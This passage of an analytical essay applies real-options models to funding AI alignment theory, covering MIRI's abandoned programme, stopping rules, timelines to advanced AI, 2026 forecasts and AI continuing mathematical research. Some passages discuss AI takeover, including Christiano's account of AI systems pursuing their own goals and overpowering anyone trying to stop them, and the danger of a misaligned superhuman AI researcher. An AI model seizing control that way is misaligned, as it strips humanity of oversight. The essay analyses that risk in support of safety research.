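The news also has to be reliable. Suppose the funder gets a signal after spending 1, and early results look promising in 80 percent of the programmes that would succeed and 20 percent of those that would fail. The programme is then worth 0.24 × 21 − 0.14 × 9 − 1 = 2.78, about half its value with a perfect signal. *Toward a behavioral theory of real options* models decisions under noisy signals and finds that, under some conditions, greater uncertainty makes commitment better than flexibility. Presumably this is because a flexible investor who reacts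 to noise will drop good projects.

Alignment researchers could learn something fairly early about how hard the problem is. ARC can use small trained networks to test Christiano's bet that a behaviour is not much harder to explain than to find. If explaining even simple learned behaviour repeatedly took far more computation than training the network, that would be a good reason to stop. ARC's success with random networks does little to settle whether the bet is right, and ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of learned structure, so the most informative work is probably still to come.

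Theorists can also prove that a goal is unreachable, which engineers seldom can. Kosoy and Pathak's hardness results, for example, mean that nobody needs to spend years looking for an efficient algorithm that solves the more general bandit problems in every case. AISI's question about the bound in a debate protocol is attractive for the same reason, since proving that the bound cannot be improved would be as informative as improving it.

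But a hardness theorem applies only to the problem as stated. Theorists can change an assumption and try again, and they are often right to, since Kosoy and Pathak's efficient algorithm works in a special case close to the intractable ones. A single negative result is therefore a weak reason to abandon an agenda, but a series of them is a much stronger reason if theorists can get around each one only by making a less realistic assumption.

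Other difficulties would show up late. Winer expects it to be years before anyone can test an answer to the question of what to align a model *to*, and developers will discover the engineering cost of a method only when they try to use it. An agenda might pass all its early mathematical tests and still fail for one of these reasons, after its funders had paid for most of it.

### A research group that stopped

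The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on alignment since about 2003, has changed course several times. From 2013 it focused on agent foundations, the theory of rational agents. In 2017 it began a more engineering-heavy programme to develop new foundations for AI that people could align. The programme sought to avoid relying on gradient descent, which trains neural networks by adjusting them in repeated small steps.

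In December 2019 MIRI thought it was making steady progress, though the concrete results were disappointing. A year later it stopped making the programme its main focus. In *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in it to keep putting their main efforts there.

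This looks like a case of technical uncertainty resolving badly. After three years of work, MIRI's leaders thought the remaining task was harder than they had thought at the start. But Soares was unsure whether the cause was MIRI's own execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. In Pindyck's model, by contrast, the funder always knows K. The cause matters more to other funders than to MIRI, which had reason to stop in any case. Another team might succeed if the problem was MIRI's execution, but would fail too if the theory was wrong. Since MIRI had kept most of the research private, outsiders could not easily judge the cause, and the field learned less from the failure than it might have.

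Another of Soares's reasons, absent from the models above, was that the work was going too slowly given how soon powerful AI might come. He argued that a group working to a deadline should drop a slow project for one with a real chance of success.

The stop was only partial, because some staff kept trying to rescue the 2017 work. MIRI acknowledged that this took time from the search for something better. Other staff left or moved to other experiments. MIRI had spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020 and expected to spend $6 million to $7.5 million in 2021, so dropping its largest programme freed researchers but saved little money. It decided against a formal fundraiser that winter because it wanted to have firmer plans to show donors first.

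Other research continued, so ending one line of research need not mean ending a field. MIRI named Kosoy's work with Alex Appel on infra-Bayesianism among its most interesting public work of 2020. That work addresses the same gap in learning theory as Kosoy's later work on bandits.

MIRI then made a larger change in its 2024 strategy update, ranking policy and communications above research, with the aim of an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. Policymakers and the public had also taken its warnings more seriously than it expected, which made it somewhat more hopeful about politics. Some of its staff had found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected.

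MIRI's 2024 decision mostly reflected a changed view of how much time remained and what else its staff could achieve, rather than new information about how hard alignment theory is. A funder who took it as fresh evidence against the mathematics would be reading too much into it. One person at MIRI who disagreed with the decision wrote in a footnote that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and suggested using its agent foundations experience to support regulation.

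The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) described this as a parting of ways, after which the members would work independently. Abram Demski, a team member, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had eliminated the team. Demski had lost much of the year's research time to the decision and then to job hunting, and still had no funding more than a month after leaving.

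In the model, a project loses no progress while idle, and K stays the same. A real team disperses, and restarting its work later would cost more. This extra cost matters only if the decision to stop might be reversed because something outside the research, such as a delay in the arrival of powerful AI, made the work worthwhile again. A reader commenting on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter raised a similar point, asking why an organisation campaigning for a pause would not keep supporting the research that people would need to do during it.

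MIRI has since kept to its new course. The latest updates on its website, from late 2026, include a memo on Chinese statements about AI governance, a news and analysis channel called AI StopWatch, and a giveaway of 1,000 e-books of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Projects that nobody stops

The right to stop has value only if the funder uses it. Suppose that in Pindyck's example the funder, on learning that the second phase is necessary, stops only with probability q and otherwise pays for it. The project is then worth

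0.4 − 0.6 × (1 − q),

which is negative if q is less than a third. A funder who accepts the option argument at the beginning and then lacks the resolve to stop would do better to use NPV.

Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that companies are often in this position. A team that misses a milestone has shown only that it could not reach that milestone with the time and money it had. It can always say that a little more of either, or a different approach, would have been enough. Unlike financial options, most research projects have no fixed expiry date. The managers who run a project have careers that depend on it, and they see fewer alternatives than the executives who oversee many projects. At one company, staff used the name "death row" for projects that management had agreed to end but that were repeatedly allowed to continue.

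Adner and Levinthal conclude that option reasoning can justify investments that NPV would reject, and that these investments may destroy value if the firm is not willing to abandon them, as option reasoning assumes it is. They expect firms that really use option reasoning to abandon projects earlier and more often than other firms.

The objection is especially strong for alignment theory because the benefits could be so large. In Pindyck's rule, the threshold rises in proportion to V. If V is the value of avoiding a catastrophe for humanity, almost no amount of bad news will push the expected cost above the threshold, and a funder following the rule would never stop. A funder has to compare the research with other ways of reducing the same risk, and count what the same people and money could have done elsewhere as part of the cost of continuing. MIRI reasoned this way in 2020, when it weighed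 trying to rescue the 2017 programme against looking for better plans.

MIRI's history is some evidence against the objection, since its leaders gave up work they had been especially excited about. But Soares doesn't mention any criterion they had set beforehand, and one organisation's candour is little evidence about the rest of the field.

The obvious reply is to set the stopping rule before the work begins. Adner and Levinthal themselves recommend this for individual projects, through milestones, strict deadlines and narrow targets. But they warn that a project may fail at its original aim and still turn up something valuable, which a team under a strict rule would have to abandon. Theoretical work is especially likely to produce such discoveries.

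*Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity* (McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, 2004) argues that the demand for rigid stopping criteria goes too far, because any rule written at the start rests on what people knew then, and the purpose of the project is to learn more. Stopping is also only one kind of flexibility, since a firm can change a project's scale or direction instead. The paper treats preset criteria as one of many practices that help organisations end projects, including stating spending limits publicly, making failure less threatening, and having different people start and evaluate a project.

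In *Real options and real tradeoffs*, Adner and Levinthal (2004) replied that their critics were treating a strategic trade-off as a simple problem of implementation. For alignment theory, their position seems stronger than their critics'. A research group that is allowed to revise its own criteria as it learns can nearly always find a reason to continue, and outsiders will struggle to tell a sensible change of direction from an excuse.

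A funder could get much of the benefit of both positions by fixing the review date and the reviewer in advance, while letting the researchers propose new goals well before the review. For work like ARC's, the funder might cut funding sharply unless the researchers fully understand at least one non-trivial example of learned structure within three years, but reserve enough money for them to write up their findings. The three-year figure is only illustrative, and the right number depends on the funder's AI timelines.

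The grant terms that Resolution has described include no such rule. The conditions on the second instalment will show Coefficient Giving how much money Resolution can use, but they don't test whether the problem has turned out to be harder than its researchers hoped.

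## How the uncertain arrival date of advanced AI changes the value

If wind power becomes cheap ten years later than planned, consumers lose ten years of savings but still get the savings after that. A solution to alignment that came ten years late might be worth nothing, because developers would already have built AI systems they could not control.

An alignment result that comes after advanced AI arrives could still be useful. Existing methods might keep working for some years, leaving time to apply the new theory to later systems, and AI systems might finish research that people had started. But the effect of the deadline is easiest to see if one ignores these possibilities at first.

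### The chance of being ready

The simplest model of AI timelines gives arrival a constant hazard rate h. The chance that it still has not happened after t years is e^(−ht), and the average wait is 1/h years. Let L be the maturation time, from the start of the research to a method that developers can run. If L is fixed, the chance that the research is ready in time is

e^(−hL).

| Hazard rate h | Average wait for arrival | 3-year research | 10-year research | 20-year research |
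|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 years | 86% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 74% | 37% | 13.5% |
| 0.2 | 5 years | 55% | 13.5% | 1.8% |

Slow research is much more sensitive to the hazard rate than fast research. When h doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the chance that 3-year research is ready in time falls by about a quarter, while the chance for 20-year research falls by nearly seven-eighths.

Speed is also worth more here than in ordinary science. At a discount rate of 3 percent and with no deadline, bringing a result forward from year 20 to year 10 makes it about a third more valuable. With h at 0.1, the same speedup makes the result 2.7 times as likely to be ready before advanced AI arrives.

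The deadline can reverse a decision to fund. In the first illustration of the option argument, spending 1 on research brought an expected gain of 1.8, assuming the result came in time. If we multiply the 1.8 by the chance that it does, the research breaks even only when that chance is at least 56 percent. The research must therefore mature within 5.9 years if h is 0.1, or within 2.9 years if h is 0.2.

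The funder can at least stop paying once arrival has made the work pointless. Take a programme that costs 1 a year (another invented figure), with no discounting. A 20-year programme would cost 20 if it ran to the end, but with h at 0.1 it would run for only 8.6 years on average. To break even, the finished result must be worth

(e^(hL) − 1) / h.

The 20-year programme then needs a payoff of 64, compared with 20 if there were no deadline. The 3-year programme needs 3.5, compared with 3. At h = 0.2, these rise to 268 and 4.1.

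Discounting adds a complication, because arrival creates the need for a solution as well as ending the time available to find one. A finished result earns nothing until arrival. If using it is then worth V, and r is the discount rate, the research is worth

V × h/(h + r) × e^(−(h + r)L)

today, before its costs. The first fraction is the same as for basic science, where a higher h could only help. Here a higher h also shrinks the last term. With r at 3 percent, 20-year research is worth 0.15V at h = 0.02, 0.06V at h = 0.1 and less than 0.01V at h = 0.2. It is worth most when arrival is about 38 years away on average. If arrival is much further off, the need is too distant to count for much. A funder who does not discount the future at all has no such optimum, and for them a later arrival always makes the research more valuable.

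### When the research itself takes an uncertain time

Theorists do not know in advance how long their work will take. If research has a constant hazard rate m of finishing, its average maturation time is 1/m. To find the chance that it finishes before arrival, one adds up, over every date t, the chance that it finishes then and that arrival has not yet happened:

∫ m·e^(−mt) · e^(−ht) dt = m/(m + h).

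For research that takes 20 years on average, m is 0.05. The chance of being ready is then 33 percent at h = 0.1 and 20 percent at h = 0.2, higher than the 13.5 and 1.8 percent for research that always takes exactly 20 years.

Uncertainty about how long research will take improves its odds of being ready before advanced AI arrives, because finishing early raises the odds more than finishing equally late lowers them. If AI's arrival has a constant hazard rate h of 0.1 per year, research that takes 10 years has a 37 percent chance of being ready in time, and research that takes 30 years has a 5 percent chance. An even gamble between the two has a 21 percent chance, compared with 13.5 percent for research that is certain to take 20 years. So if two agendas have the same average duration, a funder who needs results before AI arrives should prefer the one with the less predictable duration.

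But a constant m is a generous assumption. It means that the work is as likely to finish in its first year as in its twentieth (if it has lasted that long), which might suit the search for a single insight. Suppose instead that the research has k steps, which researchers must complete in order, and that each has its own constant hazard rate and takes L/k years on average. The chance of being ready is then

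(1 + hL/k)^(−k).

| Structure of research averaging 20 years | Ready if h = 0.1 | Ready if h = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 33% | 20% |
| Four steps | 20% | 6.3% |
| Ten steps | 16% | 3.5% |
| Fixed duration | 13.5% | 1.8% |

When a plan has more steps, good and bad luck across them tend to cancel out. ARC's plan, as Winer describes it, has at least three technical stages, followed by the question of what to align a model to, so it probably belongs in the lower half of the table.

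Funding several lines of research also helps more when their durations are unpredictable. Suppose any one of three independent agendas would be enough, and each requires a single step of random length averaging 20 years. At h = 0.1, there is a 60 percent chance that at least one finishes before advanced AI arrives. Three agendas that all took exactly 20 years would do no better than one. In practice the agendas would not be fully independent, since alignment may be harder than all the theorists think.

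### When wider timelines help

A constant hazard rate fixes the shape of the timeline, so it cannot show what happens when a funder becomes less certain about the date. A lognormal distribution can, because it has one parameter for the median and another, s, for the spread. In this distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. If the median wait is 5 years, the chance that research taking L years is ready is

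Φ((ln 5 − ln L)/s),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution.

| Spread s | 80% interval for arrival | 3-year research ready | 5-year research ready | 15-year research ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6 to 9.5 years | 85% | 50% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 1.4 to 18 years | 70% | 50% | 13.6% |
| 1.5 | 0.7 to 34 years | 63% | 50% | 23.2% |

Greater uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive raises the value of research that would be too late at the median date, because that research can succeed only if AI arrives later than the median. It lowers the value of research that would be on time at the median date, because AI might arrive before that research is finished. Volatility has the same effect on a digital option, which pays a fixed sum if a price ends above a set level. It raises the option's value when the price is well below that level and lowers it when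 the price is above.

Slow research gains from greater uncertainty partly because the median is held fixed. As s rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the average wait grows from 5.7 to 15.4 years, because the distribution stretches much further toward later dates than earlier ones. If the average is held at 8.2 years instead, the chance that 15-year research finishes before advanced AI arrives rises from 7 to 14 percent, then falls to 13 percent. A funder who becomes less certain should therefore ask whether the new doubt is mainly that AI could arrive later than expected or that it could arrive earlier.

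Uncertainty about the hazard rate, h, has a similar effect. Suppose a funder thinks h is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.2 per year. Research that takes 20 years then has a 19 percent chance of being finished before advanced AI arrives, the average of 37 percent at the lower rate and 1.8 percent at the higher one. Using the average hazard rate of 0.125 would give only 8 percent. Nearly all of the 19 percent comes from the possibility that h is 0.05. If ten years pass without advanced AI arriving, the funder should raise the probability of the lower rate from 50 to 82 percent, so research that looked marginal at the start might deserve more money.

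### A deadline that everyone can see

If the hazard rate h is constant and known, the average remaining wait for advanced AI is always 1/h years, however long the research has been running, so the funder's rule for continuing does not depend on the date. With a fixed deadline, the remaining time shrinks, so the rule can depend on the date. *Now Or Never* (Rötzer, 2015) adds a fixed deadline to Pindyck's model of a project whose cost is uncertain.

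In Rötzer's example, a firm has 20 years to finish a project that pays 3,000 on completion, and gets nothing if it misses the deadline. It can spend up to 505 a year. The first 5 maintains the project, for instance by retaining trained staff, and only the other 500 pays for progress. The interest rate is 5 percent. The expected remaining cost, K, changes at random, with an annual standard deviation of 5.5 × √K. At any time, the firm can work at full speed, pay the 5 a year and wait, or abandon the project permanently.

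With no uncertainty and plenty of time, the firm would work whenever K was below 2,601. Uncertainty lowers this threshold to 1,934 when the deadline is 20 years away. The firm waits if K is between 1,934 and 4,481, and gives up if K is higher. As the deadline approaches, the threshold for working rises to a peak of 2,361 with about five years left, then falls sharply. Five years is roughly how long a project costing 2,601 takes at full speed.

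The rise happens because waiting becomes less attractive as the deadline approaches. When K is 2,200, it will typically move by about 260 over the next year, and the firm can pay 5 to wait and observe the change. If K falls, the project has become cheaper, and if K rises, the firm has avoided committing to a project that became more expensive. With 20 years left, the only other significant drawback of waiting is a later payoff. With five years left, the firm could lose the whole payoff by waiting, so it starts work. Even closer to the deadline, most projects would take too long, though the firm will still start some that it would need luck to finish in time.

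The firm in the model considers only the future, so past spending does not influence this late burst of effort. Rötzer points out that an observer might still mistake it for an attempt to recover sunk costs.

The result depends on a difference from Pindyck's model, in which a firm learns nothing while a project is idle and so has no reason to wait. In Rötzer's version, spending 5 a year provides the same information as spending 505, so uncertainty lowers the threshold instead of raising it. Even at its peak, the threshold stays below the 2,601 that applies without uncertainty.

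If researchers could learn only by working, the late rise in the threshold would disappear. A funder would then work on any project whose option had a positive value, and extra time could never reduce that value. The threshold could therefore only fall as the deadline approached.

Alignment theory has features of both models. ARC can test Christiano's bet about explanations only by doing the research, but a small team that keeps up with the field learns with little effort from what other groups prove. An approaching deadline is therefore a good reason for a funder to start work it had delayed while waiting for others' results. If only an agenda's own researchers can discover how difficult it is, though, the funder should set a higher standard for continuing to pay for it as the deadline nears.

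### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive often refer to different events. The closest match to "arrival" as used in this section is "transformative AI", which Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, forecasts in *Broad Timelines* (2026). Ord defines it as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. In a July interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord called this "the deadline for alignment".

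Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast when AI will reach milestones such as top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another of their milestones, likely to come sooner, is the Superhuman AI Researcher, described in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Roughly, a company with such an AI would rather fire all its human researchers than employ the world's best ones without any AI. A related milestone, the full automation of AI research, appears in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering).

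In November 2026, Christiano warned about both superintelligence and takeover. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports on his lectures in Toronto, where he described a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and making the decisions, with anyone who wanted to stop them as powerless as a private citizen facing the US military. He gave separate odds for superintelligence in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

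The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a much later date. The institute asked its panellists when more than half of them would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. According to Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), the panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10 percent of experts on 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Lee contrasts this with the *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it.

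| Source and month (2026) | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, March | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Kokotajlo, in Ord, March | Top-expert-dominating AI | Median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2050 |
| Redwood Research | Full automation of AI research | A bit below 30% by the end of 2028 |
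| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano, in Patel, November | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year |
| Christiano, in Wells, November | AI takeover | "Something like a coin flip" within three years |

The November forecasts all assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so they are earlier than forecasts that allow for a slowdown. Christiano's even odds are for disaster, and AI can hardly take over before it is powerful enough to do so. His odds therefore imply at least an even chance that such AI arrives within three years if development continues at full speed. He told Patel that, allowing for some slowdown, the risk of a takeover in the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent.

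Which milestone counts as the deadline can matter as much as the date. Lifland and colleagues expect that companies would use a Superhuman AI Researcher to build still better AI, and they think the world would be in an extremely bad position if that AI researcher were misaligned. On this view, developers need a solution before AI can take over the world, so the deadline comes earlier than Ord's. The panel's median date is probably too late, because experts may take years to agree that a milestone has been reached.

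Recent history gives some reason to put more weight on the forecasts of early arrival. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. These predictions were about the near future, though, and forecasters who got them wrong could still be right that the last steps to transformative AI will be slow.

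The early forecasters have also changed their estimates. According to the *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder, which can replace a company's human programmers, from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030. In August the AI Futures Project reported little further change and somewhat more confidence, partly because three extrapolation methods gave similar dates.

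The evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, and that AI caused most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of so large a speed-up by November had been less than 4 percent. METR's estimate is rough, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. Even so, a forecaster surprised this much so soon was probably using too narrow a distribution.

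### What the forecasts imply for slow research

Ord argues that lasting disagreement among experts calls for a broad distribution over arrival dates, and that naming a single year leaves out most of what forecasters believe. In March, Kokotajlo's most likely year for top-expert-dominating AI was 2028, yet he gave only a 27 percent chance that it would arrive by then. He gave a 28 percent chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35 percent for the next, 13 percent for the one after that and 24 percent for later.

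One can use these figures to estimate the chance that research begun in March 2026 would be ready. Ord's column comes from a lognormal curve fitted to his median and interval, and the curve spreads wider above the median than below it.

| Research finishes by | Ready, on Ord's timeline | Ready, on Kokotajlo's March timeline |
|---|---|---|
| January 2033 | 70% | 37% |
| January 2037 | 54% | 24% |
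| End of 2050 | 33% | More than 10% |

On either timeline, research that takes over a decade has a reasonable chance of being in time. Ord gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He sees about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI would come first, which lowers the book's expected value by only a fifth. For projects that take 5 to 10 years, he guesses that after allowing for AI timelines, someone's best option would still be the best about half the time.

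The November forecasts leave much less time for research. If Lifland and colleagues are right, research that will not finish until the end of 2027 already has a 35 to 65 percent chance of being too late for top-expert-dominating AI. If Christiano's 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year applied every year, 3-year research would have a 30 percent chance of being ready in time, and 10-year research less than 2 percent. The hazard rate probably would not stay constant, though. If several years passed without superintelligence, the most likely reason would be some obstacle that forecasters had missed, and the rate should then fall.

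Nearly all the value of slow research comes from the possibility that the early forecasters are wrong. If a funder gives three-quarters weight to arrival before 2030 and one-quarter to Ord's distribution, research finishing in January 2037 would have about a 13 percent chance of being ready before AI arrives, all of it from the weight on Ord's distribution. Moving the early date from 2029 to 2027 would not change that figure. The funder should therefore look for evidence about whether AI could take fifteen years to arrive, and can ignore most arguments about whether it will take one year or three.

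The value also depends on how long a solution would take. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) in July that a decade of research by humans alone would probably not be enough to solve alignment, and that he did not expect anyone to solve it in time. Combined with his timelines, this implies that human theorists have almost no chance of finishing. Christiano's 10 percent estimate for ARC's most ambitious goals, by contrast, already includes the risk of running out of time, so a funder who multiplied it by the probability of finishing in time would count that risk twice.

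Timelines affect how much research adds to other people's work, as well as whether it is ready in time. Ord notes that AI safety is likely to be more neglected now than later. If AI takes 20 years to arrive, many more people will probably work on alignment in the meantime, and some of them might reach the same results without today's grant. That makes slow research less valuable in the worlds where it would be ready in time. The world would also be least prepared if AI arrived early, which is a reason to give short timelines more weight than their probability alone would justify.

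Ord also argues that the longer AI takes to arrive, the less it is likely to resemble today's systems, which favours theory. Nine years before his essay, researchers had not yet invented the transformer, the network design that large language models use. Research tied to current models may therefore be obsolete by the time it matures, whereas a more general theory could still apply. Kosoy's agenda assumes little about how developers will build an AI, so it seems less likely to become obsolete than methods designed for particular kinds of neural network. But it is also likely to need the most time, because it is so far removed from any existing system.

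## What unfinished theory is worth if AI researchers can continue it

A research programme that human theorists have not finished when advanced AI arrives might still be valuable if AI systems can take over the work. Vladimir Nesov made this argument on the forum LessWrong in April 2025, in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Nesov, 2025). Once AI systems can do alignment research, somebody will have to decide what they work on. If people have no half-developed agenda to hand over, they will have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about which directions are worth pursuing.

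The argument holds even if timelines are short. Nesov thinks it can make sense to prioritise work that people could not hope to make practical for decades, because the immediate aim is only to understand a direction well enough to tell an AI how to pursue it. Nesov had agent foundations and decision theory in mind. Research on interpreting language models, or on controlling models that may be misaligned, could more plausibly be useful before any handoff. One reader, Kabir Kumar, suggested that a more accurate title would say that the value of long-horizon research under short timelines is in prompting future AIs.

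### The retained fraction

In option terms, Nesov changes the payoff at expiry. Let p be the chance that the research is ready when advanced AI arrives, and V the value of a finished result. If unfinished work keeps a fraction f of that value, the research is worth

V × [p + (1 − p) × f]

before its costs. When f is zero, the quantity in brackets is just the chance of being ready. The table gives that quantity for a hazard rate of 0.2, at which advanced AI arrives after five years on average.

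| Time the research takes | f = 0 | f = 0.1 | f = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 55% | 59% | 68% |
| 10 years | 14% | 22% | 39% |
| 20 years | 2% | 12% | 31% |

Even a small f greatly raises the value of slow research relative to fast research. The 3-year project is worth 30 times as much as the 20-year one when f is zero, but five times as much when f is 0.1.

Another reader, Charbel-Raphaël, objected that short timelines probably make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. If we read that as an estimate of f, Charbel-Raphaël and Nesov disagree less than it sounds, since a 20-year programme that keeps a tenth of its value is still worth six times what it would be if nobody could continue it. But Charbel-Raphaël's main concern was that deep theory takes time away from work on existing models or governance, so whether a tenth is enough depends on what those alternatives would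 achieve.

A constant f is too simple, because a programme that stops after a month leaves less behind than one that stops a year before completion. Suppose f, the retained fraction, grows in proportion to the work completed and reaches 0.3 just before the end. The 20-year programme is then worth about 9 percent of V instead of 31 percent, because on average it would be less than a quarter complete when AI cut it short.

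The fraction should also count only what the unfinished work adds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that weak AI researchers would have a 10 percent chance of completing an agenda with the human work and a 5 percent chance without it. For moderately good researchers the chances are 60 and 20 percent, and for extremely good ones 95 and 90 percent. The human work then adds 40 percentage points for the moderately good researchers and only 5 for the others. Nesov's argument is therefore strongest if AI becomes good enough to continue a line of theory some time before it becomes good enough to choose one.

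That interval could be less than a year, based on the forecasts of Lifland and colleagues. If 15 years of human work remained, AI researchers working 30 times as fast would finish it in six months.

Unfinished theory keeps its value only if someone assigns AI researchers to it, it helps them get further, they have enough time, and people can tell whether the result is right. If each condition independently had a 60 percent chance of being met, f would be 0.13, close to Charbel-Raphaël's figure of a tenth.

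### Who would run the agenda

In a reply to Nesov, Nikola Jurkovic argued that if the leaders of an AI company do not respect a line of research, their AI agents are unlikely to pursue it, and the human work on it will probably be wasted. He therefore advised theorists to build credibility and a widely accepted account of how their work would help, and to put off engineering-heavy projects until engineering is cheap. There may also be a period when agents can carry out research but not manage it. Companies will then want human experts to supervise the agents, and they are less likely to hire theorists they have never heard of.

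John Wentworth thought Jurkovic had the wrong decision-makers in mind. Wentworth argued that no company has a lasting technical lead, so as long as one of them keeps selling something close to its best model, theorists can use that model for their own research agendas without anyone's permission. They would mainly need the skill to use it well.

Lucas Teixeira answered that the companies do have an advantage in computing power, and that once AI can automate research, they will keep more of that power for their own projects and outsiders will fall behind. Finishing alignment theory sooner does not help if catastrophic AI comes sooner still. Wentworth replied that at least five companies had plenty of computing power and only one needed to sell it, and doubted that alignment research would run short of it anyway. Thane Ruthenis thought the companies might all stop selling at about the same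 point, such as when their models became extremely useful for cyberattacks, or might sell only to large, vetted customers. If progress accelerates, being 90 days behind could mean a gap as wide as the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

Events in 2026 partly support each side. *QED* (2026) describes an open-source system that combines several AI models. Given only problem statements, the system produced original proofs for five open research projects, and experts in each field then assessed the proofs. But the companies' internal models produced two of the year's most striking results, a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and the solution of the invariant subspace problem.

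Outsiders may need help even to check such work. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, ran out of computer memory when he tried to compile the Fermat proof, as he recounts in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his blog, Xena. Anthropic, whose AI had written the proof, gave him temporary use of a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Wentworth seems right about the present, since theorists can already do a lot of mathematics with tools that anyone can use. Ruthenis's worry applies to a later period, when the models are stronger and the companies have more reasons to keep them private. An agenda that still needed years of work then would probably depend on a company's decision, so Jurkovic's advice about credibility still holds.

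### What AI can now prove

The handoff was still a prediction when Nesov wrote, but it has now begun in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

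In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports further successful checks, including checks of a shorter version of about 76,000 lines. People are taking longer to understand the proof. Rubinstein is writing a guide for human readers with help from three AI systems. The 22 November draft is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms, none of which it proves outright.

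On 2 December, Anthropic released a computer-checked solution to the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles) must map some closed subspace, other than the zero subspace and the whole space, into itself. An internal Claude model constructed an operator that does not. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) found that the formal statement matches the original problem and that three separate checkers accept the proof. Anthropic's researchers had read the argument, confirmed it and improved the presentation. This time people can read the paper, since it is five pages long, according to *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026).

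AI also proves theorems in bulk. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician, notes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that in October OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers on which its models had worked for an average of three hours each. Three have since been retracted because of a sign error. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five other specialists in formal proof responded that AI "has become remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally".

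In March, *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) found that AI agents designing algorithms combined and adapted known techniques well but struggled to produce new concepts, and often patched a flawed approach instead of changing direction. That finding may already be out of date for proofs, because the Lean and Mathlib communities refer to "new ideas" in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

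The Fermat proof is the closest thing so far to a handoff of unfinished human work. Buzzard had led a project since 2024, with a five-year grant, to formalise the theorem by rewriting its known proof in Lean, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude finished the job in eleven days. It also reports that people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

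Some of the earlier human work carried over, since Claude built on Mathlib and on code from Buzzard's project. But Claude followed a 1995 exposition of the original proof, while Buzzard had been formalising a more modern proof, as he explains in Xena's *FLT*. Mathlib, a general-purpose library, kept its value better than his choice of proof did. Less alignment theory should carry over, because Claude had a complete human proof to work from and AIs continuing alignment theory would not.

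### What a machine can check

Much of alignment theory lacks the kind of exact statement that the Riemann hypothesis, the invariant subspace problem and Fermat's Last Theorem had long before AI worked on them. In a February roundup, Anthropic (2026) relayed a warning from First Proof's creators, who test AI on research mathematics, that most modern research is working out what the question is. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

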